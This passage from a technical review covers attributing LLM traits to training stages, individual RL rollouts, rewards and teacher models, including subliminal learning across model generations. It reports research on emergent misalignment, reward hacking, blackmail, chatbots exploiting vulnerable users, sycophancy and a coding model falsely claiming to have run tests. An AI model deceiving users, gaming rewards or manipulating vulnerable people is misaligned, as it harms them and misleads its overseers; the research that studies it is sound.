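*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared RL with SFT by training OLMo 2 7B Instruct on the same school math problems with each method. The RL method, GRPO, used the model's own answers, while SFT used answers written by DeepSeek R1. SFT brought larger gains on one math benchmark and larger losses on most tests of general knowledge. It also changed the parameters more and moved next-token probabilities further from where they started. The paper presents these results as a preliminary sign that RL amplifies existing capabilities while SFT replaces old skills with new ones.

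SFT and GRPO differed in two other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the training method. SFT worked well only with a learning rate about 50 times higher than GRPO's, which by itself would produce larger changes, and the researchers acknowledge this confound. SFT also used text from a different model. SFT on the model's own best answers might have looked much more like amplification, and Li and Liu argue that the source of the responses matters more than whether the training is called SFT or RL.

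Chess lets researchers examine this question more closely because they can calculate a model's probability for every legal move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to a billion parameters on human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations, and then ran RL on puzzles, rewarding only fully correct solutions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the SFT model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the SFT model already preferred.

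If RL only sharpened the SFT model by raising all its probabilities to the same power, the ranking of moves would never change. Shen and colleagues found that this described the results only moderately well, with large differences between positions, so RL did more than favor the moves the SFT model already preferred. However, even a modest run would sample many moves with a probability of 4%, since such a move appears about once in 25 attempts. Making these moves more common is still amplification in the sense that the SFT model already produces them, and the 5% cutoff does not distinguish them from moves with a probability of one in a million.

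The growth of the wrong moves is the more interesting result for tracing a trait. The test puzzles did not appear in training, so RL never rewarded those moves in those positions. Their growth presumably generalized from training on other positions. Shen and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, but used it only to confirm that longer pretraining leads to better results and faster improvement in RL. They did not repeat the analysis of individual choices on that model.

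### From abilities to dispositions

Findings about abilities only partly apply to dispositions, because a low rate means something different for each. A user who can check proofs may need only one correct proof in 64 attempts, so a base model that succeeds 2% of the time arguably has the ability already. But a disposition is a matter of how often a model does something, and a model that threatens people in 2% of test scenarios is very different from one that does so in 60%. If RL caused that increase, it would be true that RL only amplified the trait, but that description would leave out most of what matters. If a model counts as having the trait only when it threatens people in at least 20% of scenarios, the trait would also have first appeared during RL.

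Acting on a disposition usually takes less skill than writing a proof. A fluent model can already write a threat or flatter a user, so the obstacle that stopped two of Qu's models will seldom arise, except perhaps in elaborate schemes. The effect of the reward is harder to reason about, because developers reward correct answers on purpose but hardly anyone rewards blackmail. A bad disposition therefore has to grow either because it accompanies behavior the reward favors or because the model generalizes to it from such behavior.

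In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers on narrow sets of questions, and the models became misaligned more broadly. A reward is a single number and carries far less information about how to behave than a written demonstration, so the researchers infer that RL may have used a representation the model already had. Models without safety training became considerably more misaligned than models with it. The researchers suspect that the starting model matters more in RL than in SFT because in RL it generates the responses it is trained on.

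The starting point may also explain why studies have reached different conclusions about whether reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, leads to wider misbehavior. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, thezvi quotes a 2025 Anthropic study that gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack before training it on real coding environments. The model learned to hack and then misbehaved in other ways. Presenting hacking as acceptable during training removed the wider misbehavior, though the model still learned to hack. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that hacked frequently after RL alone without becoming broadly misaligned. The experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show that the hints caused the different results.

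Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found that even training data expressing harmless tastes made several models misaligned when those tastes were unpopular, and that the unpopularity was responsible. Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) found that RL with harmless rewards amplified emergent misalignment after a short SFT warm-up. "Amplified" fits because the model had already been through the warm-up when RL began. As with the villainous stories and the harsh reward, measuring how the warm-up and RL interact requires runs without the warm-up and runs without RL.

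Earlier training can change the outcome of RL in different ways. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* trained 11 models in three environments and found that earlier safety training reduced harmful behavior in some environments and increased it in others. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* found that the outcome of RL also depended on SFT. A Qwen model that had learned to name the best chess move directly began to write reasoning during RL that didn't match its moves. When SFT used sequences of several moves instead, the reasoning after RL stayed faithful and the model played about as well. RL may also change little, as Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini with and without its later training stages suggests.

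### What to report about the origin

A claim that RL created or amplified a trait should come with the behavior's rate before RL, the average reward of responses with the behavior minus that of responses without it, and the number of rollouts. The rate should be measured on the training prompts with the same sampling settings as in RL, because Gemma's held-out score of zero missed the successes that mattered. The rewards should be compared within the same prompt, because otherwise a behavior that is common on easy prompts would appear to raise reward more than it does.

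Suppose that before RL, a coding model falsely claims in one of every 2,000 rollouts that it has run its tests. The RL run contains 400,000 rollouts, and those with the false claim score 0.3 higher than others on the same prompts. Even if the rate never rose, the model would make the claim about 200 times, so RL could amplify the existing behavior by rewarding it. If the scores were equal, a rise in false claims would need another explanation, such as generalization from a different rewarded habit. The training prompts may give the model no opportunity to show a trait like blackmail, so the count can be zero throughout the run. In that case, only retraining with a different reward would show whether RL contributed.

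Researchers who find no instances of a trait before RL should also report how many samples they drew. Finding none in 1,000 samples rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. A rate just below that would still give RL nearly 300 occurrences to reinforce in 100,000 rollouts. To argue that RL had nothing to amplify, researchers would need to draw at least as many samples from the starting model as there were rollouts in the RL run.

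## Attributing a trait to rollouts the model generated itself

Once RL has made a trait common, a developer may want to know which rollouts caused it. For DPO, Xiao and Aranguri traced OLMo 2's harmful compliance to particular preference pairs, which they could remove before repeating the stage with the rest of the data unchanged. An RL run has no fixed dataset, because removing one rollout slightly changes the model, which then generates different rollouts for the rest of the run.

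### The two effects of a rollout

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a rollout affects the final model. The optimization effect works the same way in other training stages. Training on the rollout changes the parameters, and later updates shrink, preserve or amplify that change. The sampling effect occurs only when the model generates its own training data. The changed parameters make some later rollouts more likely and others less likely, which changes the data the model trains on next.

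In an invented example, a model flatters the user in 1% of its responses, and RL happens to reward flattery. Each round of training uses 100 rollouts, and each flattering rollout raises the rate by 0.5 percentage points. The first round contains one flattering rollout on average, which raises the rate to 1.5%, so the second round contains 1.5 on average. The expected rate therefore grows by half each round and reaches 11.4% after six rounds.

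Removing the flattering rollout from the first round lowers the final rate by only 0.5 points if all the later rollouts stay as they were. If the changed model generates its own later rollouts, it ends up one round behind, and the final rate falls by 3.8 points.

| After round | Rate with the rollout | Rate without it, later rollouts resampled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 points |
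| 2 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 7.6% | 5.1% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 11.4% | 7.6% | 3.8 |

The two ways of counting also give different totals. With later rollouts held fixed, the run's 21 or so flattering rollouts contribute 0.5 points each, which adds up to the whole rise of 10.4 points. With resampling, their separate but-for effects sum to 22.8 points, more than twice the rise, because the effect of an early rollout includes the effects of later ones it made possible. The villainous stories and the harsh reward produced the same kind of double counting.

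These figures are averages, and a real run would be much less regular. At a rate of 1%, a batch of 100 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing no flattery. Even if every rerun started with the same first round, the final rate would typically vary by 4 or 5 points. Measuring the 3.8-point effect with a standard error of 1 point would take about 40 reruns with the rollout and 40 without it. Doing that for every rollout in a large run would take too much compute for any developer, so attribution has to rely on estimates.

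### Estimating both effects with RL-IF

Liu and colleagues define the effect of removing a rollout z as

f(θ₋z) − f(θ),

where f is the score of interest, θ the final parameters, and θ₋z the final parameters of a run that leaves z out of one update and generates all later rollouts afresh. Their estimator, RL-IF, follows the displacement that z caused through the rest of training, much as unrolling does for other stages. Each later update changes the displacement Δ according to

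Δ_new = A Δ_old + B Δ_start.

Here Δ_old is the displacement just before the update, and Δ_start is the displacement at the start of the round, when the model generated that round's rollouts. The optimization term, A, is I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature. With one parameter, A is the factor 1 − ηh that determines how much of a displacement remains after SFT.

The sampling term, B, is −η times the average of ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ over the round's rollouts x, where ℓ(x) is the training loss on x and P(x) is the probability that the model generates it. The product ∇log P(x)ᵀ Δ_start estimates how much more likely the displaced model was to generate x, and −η∇ℓ(x) is the push that x gives the parameters. B Δ_start therefore averages the pushes from later rollouts, weighting each by the change in its probability. (In the round that contains z, the rollouts already exist, so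 this term is zero.)

In the flattery example, the rate can serve as the only parameter. A is 1, because nothing reduces the displacement. B is 0.5, because a rate one point higher yields one more flattering rollout per batch, which adds half a point to the rate. The displacement grows by a factor of 1.5 in each of the five later rounds, from 0.5 to 3.8, whereas without B it would stay at 0.5.

In their main test, however, Liu and colleagues found that dropping B made almost no difference. They trained two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, to move. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an RL method that limits how much the model changes in each round, in this case with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's choices have changed. Each training record described a single action. The researchers removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, retrained 32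 times after each removal with fresh rollouts, and compared the average change with the sum of the removed records' scores. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| RL-IF with both terms | 0.192 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| TracIn, which compares gradients but ignores both effects on later training | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |

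A correlation of about 0.2 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the two versions of RL-IF could agree closely and both miss much of the true effect. The test also covered only two consecutive rounds, and in the flattery example the two calculations differ by a quarter of a point after two rounds but by 3.3 points after six. As with the scores for whole stages, a correlation can't show whether the estimated effects are the right size.

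Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from leaving out the sampling term. The error grows slowly with the number of rounds, but only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the rounds after the removed rollout. With that schedule, removing the first flattering rollout would cause a drop of 1.4 points instead of 3.8. If the learning rate stays constant, the proof's more general bound can grow exponentially. Their experiment settings list a single learning rate per task.

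The sampling term mattered in one of their experiments, which used FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice. They used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of removing individual records. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 with both terms and 0.46 without the sampling term. The 0.46 figure has a standard error of 0.16, so the size of the gap is uncertain. FrozenLake had a learning rate 50 times higher than Ant's and far lower curvature, both of which give the sampling term more weight relative to the optimization term.

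It is unclear which of these cases RL on a language model resembles more. Liu and colleagues applied RL-IF to a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, but they used the version without the sampling term and looked only two rounds ahead. They caution that their finding of a small sampling effect "need not hold universally". The finding seems most likely to fail for a rare trait that RL makes common, because the trait's growth depends on how often the model happens to produce it.

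### Local attribution and filtering

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem of later rollouts by looking at one round at a time. Within a round, the model has already generated its data, so the dataset is fixed. They score each record z by

score(z) = Σ ∇f(θ_j) · ∇L(θ_j, z),

where L is the objective that PPO tries to increase and the sum runs over the updates in that round that use z. The score is positive if training on z pushes f upward. For a trait, f could be the log-probability of a flattering response.

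They used this method to study how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had turned out better than expected, or another action had turned out worse, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar traffic situations. Near the end, the scores were mostly noise. The records that most influence a behavior can therefore change considerably while the behavior steadily becomes more common.

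A local score doesn't measure how a rollout affects later rounds. In the flattery example, every flattering rollout scores 0.5 points, even though a first-round rollout is worth 3.8 points when resampling is included. The score can also have the wrong sign. In a spacecraft-landing task, Liu and colleagues found records that appeared harmful in the short term but improved the final policy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation and warn that errors from ignoring later sampling may compound exponentially. A high local score is evidence that a rollout pushed the model toward flattery when the model trained on it, but not that the finished model would flatter less without it.

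A more immediate use of these scores is to filter out unhelpful rollouts during training. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text, they dropped the data with negative scores, roughly half of the total, and cut the total running time to about a quarter. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) filtered rollouts for reasoning tasks by comparing each rollout's gradient with the gradient on a set of solutions that people preferred, and discarding rollouts whose gradient pointed away from it. Their models did significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 settings. Among rollouts with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained flawed reasoning, such as a wrong step that happened to give the right result.

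Shu and colleagues found that dropping half the rollouts at random did worse than filtering by score, so the scores do carry information about which rollouts help. But an improvement from filtering doesn't show that the removed rollouts caused the trait, because a remedy can work without acting on the trait's origin, as with Claude's blackmail. To test whether certain rollouts caused a trait, a researcher would need to score them for that trait, remove them, let training continue with new rollouts and measure the trait at the end. A control run would remove the same number of rollouts at random.

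### A planted behavior with a known cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for testing attribution methods on a behavior whose cause is known. The behavior is to answer prompts that contain the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT". Nautiyal first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a short SFT warm-up on 10 examples, then ran 1,000 steps of RL with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts received a bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should identify the rollouts that got the bonus.

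Retraining supports the claim that these rollouts matter. In an earlier version of the experiment, which offered the bonus throughout training, Nautiyal removed the boosted rollouts and retrained with three different seeds. The share of 20 test prompts that elicited QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30. Removing the same number of random rollouts did not change that share for any seed. The smallest drop is only three prompts, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the contrast with random removal held for all three seeds.

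The gradient methods were much worse at finding the responsible rollouts. Nautiyal first gave every rollout in a training step the same score, based on the gradient for the whole step. About 40% of the top-ranked rollouts had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the behavior, matched or beat the best targeted method on two of three seeds. Under GRPO's normalization, a group whose rewards are all equal gives no update, and the bonus made rewards unequal. Steps with boosted rollouts therefore tended to have larger gradients regardless of which behavior the bonus favored. When Nautiyal compared only the early steps that had changed the model, every method was within about 3 points of chance, so the methods had identified when the model was training but not which rollouts taught it QZXBT.

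A version of local attribution that was limited to recent rollouts found none of the boosted ones, because the bonus had ended long before the end of the run.

Nautiyal then scored individual rollouts. This test used new rollouts from the checkpoint at step 100 because the training logs had kept only hashes of the original text. By then, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model. As a result, a response's fluency, measured by the average log-probability of its tokens, predicted whether it contained QZXBT at least as well as any of the gradient methods compared with it. A method that only detected typical responses would therefore have appeared to detect the trait.

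After a correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed. The last two rows of the table give the probability that, within the same group, a measure ranks a rollout with QZXBT above one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted rollouts among those ranked highest, best targeted method | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| Boosted rollouts among those ranked highest, gradient size alone | 42% | 40% | 39% |
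| Ranking within groups by gradient direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Ranking within groups by gradient size | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

With seed 1, the direction of the gradient appeared to identify the behavior and its size didn't, while with seed 0 the reverse appeared true. Even sampling new rollouts from the same seed-1 checkpoint lowered the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. The strength of the trait also varied, with the three final models producing QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts under identical settings.

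Nautiyal found a signal that held for all three seeds by isolating the gradient from the QZXBT tokens and comparing it with a target built from places where those tokens occurred in real responses. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, but they were close to zero or negative when the target simply put QZXBT at the start of a reply. The behavior is thus consistently detectable in the gradient of a few tokens, but the rest of a long response obscures it. Scoring individual passages is therefore more promising than scoring whole rollouts, although this trait is a single odd word that a text search could also find. Other traits, such as flattery, may be spread over an entire response, and the rollouts that cause a trait may not even contain it.

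Nautiyal tested only one small model and one RL algorithm, so these failures may not occur in other settings. They do show that a convincing attribution result would need a comparison with gradient size and fluency, several training seeds, and more than one set of rollouts per checkpoint. It would also need a check that the gradient data cover the relevant parameters. An early version of BehaviorTrace recorded only the first 65,536 parameters, which left out the trigger words.

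### When an earlier stage made the rollout likely

Even a perfect attribution method would answer only part of the question. Suppose the model flattered in 1% of its responses before RL because of SFT. The first flattering rollout was then a product of SFT, and crediting that rollout with 3.8 points doesn't explain what made it likely. In a real example from BehaviorTrace, the model with seed 0 still produced QZXBT on about 65% of the test prompts after Nautiyal had removed the boosted rollouts, presumably because of the warm-up. The removed rollouts account for the other 35 points, but the warm-up had made them likely too.

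*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* shows how much the effect of RL can depend on the starting model. In one of its environments, a chatbot acting as a therapist earned reward for satisfying simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as substance abuse. The researchers put two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, through the same RL as their chat versions. Both base models learned to exploit the vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size as the base models did so little or not at all. The researchers attribute the difference to safety training, which makes harmful responses less likely to be sampled and rewarded. Attributing the base models' harmful behavior to the rollouts that taught it would be accurate, but it would not explain why the chat models of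 that size produced so few such rollouts.

This difference wasn't visible in the initial rollouts. The chat versions of Qwen1.5 with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable tendency to exploit vulnerable users, yet after RL the 4-billion-parameter model did so more than the two smallest models in the family. Across all 11 chat models, tests run before RL with 100 samples per model predicted the outcome poorly.

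The but-for effect of a rollout is still meaningful. SFT made the flattering rollout possible, and that rollout in turn raised the final rate by 3.8 points. Within RL, the causal chain leads back to things the model did not generate: the starting checkpoint, the prompts, the environment, the reward, the sampling settings and the random seed. The developer deliberately chooses all of these except the seed.

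### The reward, the environment and the prompts

It is awkward to attribute a trait to a single rollout because that rollout may never occur again. A developer who reruns RL with a new seed gets different rollouts, so a list of the harmful ones from the last run is not directly useful. Changes to the reward or the prompts carry over to every rerun, and the developer can average their effects over seeds. The table lists several changes to the flattery example, with rollouts resampled after each change.

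| Change | Rate after six rounds | But-for effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | |
| Remove the first flattering rollout | 7.6% | 3.8 points |
| Halve the starting rate with different SFT data | 5.7% | 5.7 points |
| Replace half the prompts with ones that never elicit flattery | 3.8% | 7.6 points |
| Stop rewarding flattery | 1.0% | 10.4 points |

Removing the reward for flattery has the largest effect of the four changes, but the other three also work. The best unit depends on what the developer can change.

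To check whether the reward accidentally favors the trait, a developer can start by comparing the scores of rollouts with and without the trait on the same task. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes finding one such reward signal this way. But a reward can favor a trait without requiring it. In the therapist environment, responses could also gain reward by asking the user questions, and larger chat models mostly found harmless ways like this to score well. So whether this reward instills the harmful behavior depends on the model being trained.

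The environment can matter as much as the reward. The same researchers used a second environment in which users asked a general-purpose chatbot for advice about trying something harmful. The reward again came from user satisfaction, but larger models learned to do more harm (a rank correlation of 0.81 between size and harm), whereas in the therapist environment they did less (−0.84). The researchers then changed the second environment in three steps to make it more like the first. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The results approached those of the therapist environment only after the researchers also stated which users were vulnerable and removed the differences in writing style between vulnerable users and the rest. Without these changes, larger models were apparently better at noticing which users wanted validation and giving it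 to them.

Prompts are the unit closest to a training example in SFT. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, define the influence of a training prompt s on a test prompt s′ as

∇J(s) · ∇J(s′),

where J(s) is the expected reward on s. This averages over all the rollouts that the model might generate for the prompt, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky sample. Estimating it properly takes new rollouts each time the model changes, and in one of their setups, generating a batch took about nine times as long as training on it. They therefore reuse rollouts from the starting model and reweight them by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce them. By selecting the most influential 10% of prompts in each phase, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics in 2.66 times fewer steps.

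Reweighting saved rollouts can't reveal that a prompt began to elicit flattery after the rollouts were saved if none of them contains flattery. Zhu and colleagues expect reweighting to be accurate only while the model stays close to its starting point, and a trait that RL has made common is a sign that the model has moved away from that point. A developer tracing such a trait would need to collect new rollouts at several checkpoints.

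Larger units can still interact. *MiRL* (2026) describes a method for correcting misbehavior, such as claiming success without checking, in agents that work in a computer terminal. The researchers added the method's three parts one at a time and measured the score on a set of terminal tasks. Training on the environments where the agent misbehaved lowered the score from 43.4% to 37.4%. Starting rollouts from the point of misbehavior then added 7.9 points, and a reward that also penalized misbehavior added another 6.5. The choice of environments lowered the score on its own, but it supplied the starting points that the second part needed.

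Rerunning RL from the same checkpoint with a different reward, environment or set of prompts includes the sampling effect, because each model generates its own rollouts. Scores for individual rollouts are most useful before the reruns, for choosing which rewards or prompts to change. Since all the reruns start from the same checkpoint, they can't explain why the model already flattered in 1% of its responses at that checkpoint.

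## Traits inherited from other models' outputs

A student model may already flatter users in 1% of its responses before RL begins because its SFT data came from a teacher model that learned to flatter during its own RL. Comparing the student's checkpoints would correctly show that the flattery first appeared during SFT, and retraining the student on different SFT data would correctly show that the flattery depended on the original data. Neither experiment would identify the source of the flattery, which was a reward in the teacher's RL, because both examine only the student's training.

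### How a reward for one personality reached the next model

OpenAI traced a harmless trait along such a route in April 2026. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

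The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

The Nerdy prompt explained some of the whimsy but not why mentions of goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI compared RL rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts on the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the rollouts with these words higher. Although that reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, mentions without the prompt grew during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

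OpenAI also reuses rollouts as SFT data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

| Step | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favored creature words | Higher scores for rollouts with the words in 76.2% of datasets | The reward made the words more common |
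| The habit spread to other prompts | Nearly equal proportional growth with and without the Nerdy prompt | The growth without the prompt came from Nerdy training |
| The habit entered the SFT data | Many examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data | Rewarded rollouts had carried the words there |
| The next model picked it up | More goblins in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 | Reused rollouts reinforced the habit |

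The first inference is the safest, since RL makes higher-scoring rollouts more likely. The second is weaker, because another reward that favored creatures under every prompt would also have produced parallel growth. The last is the least certain, because GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its own RL may have included the same reward. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward or without the creature examples, so the effect of removing either is unknown.

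Someone who had only GPT-5.5's checkpoints and SFT data would have found goblins in the data and could reasonably, but wrongly, have attributed the trait to SFT. Tracing it to the Nerdy reward required records of an earlier model's RL. OpenAI has since removed that reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Filtering is comparatively easy here because the trait consists of a few unusual words.

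### Preference pairs that look neutral

Olmo 3 7B's sycophancy rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, but Blank and colleagues found no example in the preference data of an assistant dropping a correct answer under pressure. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. In those 11, both responses do what the user asks, and the preferred one is simply better.

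The data doesn't favor agreement in general either. A judge model labeled 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing the user's stance. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues trace the trait to the difference between the models that wrote the responses. On the same test, Qwen3-32B, the chosen model in nearly half of the pairs, is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected one. The implicit reward that best explains such pairs is

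r(y) = ln( p_C(y) / p_R(y) ),

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models give to response y. DPO therefore pushes the student to become more like one model and less like the other, and this could include differences that no single pair makes visible. If the two models' sycophancy rates are s_C and s_R, the push toward sycophancy should be roughly ln(s_C/s_R), or about 3.1 for the two Qwen models.

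To test this, the researchers rewrote the responses with different pairs of teachers, drawn from nine models in three families, and trained 15 students. The log-ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. In one pairing, the student's rate was 12% before DPO. It rose to 35% with Qwen3-32B as the chosen model and fell to 0.6% with the labels reversed. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the 34-point difference came from which response was labeled "preferred".

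The contrast between the two responses matters more than the preferred response alone. SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that train on a contrast produced at least as much as DPO. The result also held for a different student, Tülu 3 8B. It became slightly less sycophantic in its original DPO stage, but its sycophancy rate more than doubled when the two Qwen models rewrote the pairs.

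The correlation doesn't prove that the students learned sycophancy itself. Larger models in the study tended to be more sycophantic, so teachers that differed widely in sycophancy often differed widely in ability too. Becoming more like the more capable teacher could itself make a student more sycophantic. Comparing two teachers of equal ability but different sycophancy would separate these explanations.

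Xiao and Aranguri's probe had worked against harmful compliance in OLMo 2, but using it to drop 60,000 preference pairs did not reduce sycophancy in Olmo 3. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs of the Qwen type was enough to reach the DPO checkpoint's level of sycophancy, so a developer could discard over 70% of the whole dataset and still get an equally sycophantic model.

A dataset can carry a strong signal that is undetectable in individual examples. If the pairs in a dataset pushed a model toward sycophancy by an average of 0.01 units each, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, only 50.4% of them would push in that direction, and no reader could pick them out. But over 125,000 pairs, the average pushes would add up to 1,250 units, while the random variation would typically add up to about 350.

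Knowing which two models were the teachers is therefore more informative about this trait than examining the pairs. Outsiders cannot trace the trait further back than these teachers, because Qwen3-32B has no public base model that could show when its own sycophancy arose.

### Subliminal learning

Preference pairs are ordinary prose, and small differences in tone might carry a trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass through data unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. The student, which is the same model without the system prompt, trains on the remaining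 answers. After training, it names cats as its favorite animal more often than before.

Cloud's team explained this with a theorem about models that share their initial parameters. In a simple version, the student starts at θ₀ and the teacher is at θ₀ + d, where d is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J d, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

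Δθ = η Jᵀ J d,

and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

d · Δθ = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap is nonnegative for every input, so imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. A student with a different initialization would have different derivatives, K, and imitation would move it by η Kᵀ J d, which could point in any direction. This fits the finding that transfer mostly failed between different models. However, the theorem covers only a small step and doesn't determine how much of a trait will transfer.

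Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's system prompt acts largely by adding one direction to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, whose directions couldn't steer the model at all, did not transfer.

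Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, and that it depended on the prompt. In one of their tests, a student trained under Qwen's default system prompt named wolves 50% of the time with that prompt and 13% with an empty one. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, when all its parameters were trained.

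They also found that shared initialization isn't necessary. They trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and control students on numbers from models without the preference. They then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students above every control | Typical increase among those students |
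|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point made the effect far larger in Pythia but wasn't required for it. In OLMo models with 1 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, at 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models with a different initialization and corpus. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also made the student worse at predicting text in general, so a developer might not find such a student useful.

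Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. As in the preference data, any one example looks normal and the pattern exists only across the whole set.

A student may also acquire a trait its teacher didn't have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colors and found that training on one teacher's data strengthened clusters of similar preferences. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that such data draws out tendencies the student already has rather than giving it new information. On that view, the tendencies come from the student's pretraining, and the teacher's training determines which of them grows stronger.

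### Ten generations of numbers

A trait can originate more than one model back. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on those numbers, had it write sequences for the next copy, and repeated this for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the owl-trained model always named owls. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, but the original Qwen never mentioned an owl in 300 responses.

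Without Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving models on every question. Adding the tenth generation's own shift to the original Qwen's activations made the original Qwen mention owls in 19% of responses, even with no system prompt. A behavioral test run only without the default prompt would therefore have missed the trait.

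These chains were favorable cases. Every generation started from the same base, and Vo and colleagues picked two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the numbers-only filter. Still, an investigator who worked back from the last model would find ten datasets of plain numbers before reaching the only text about owls, which is in the training data of the first model in the chain.

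### Why filters fail on SFT data

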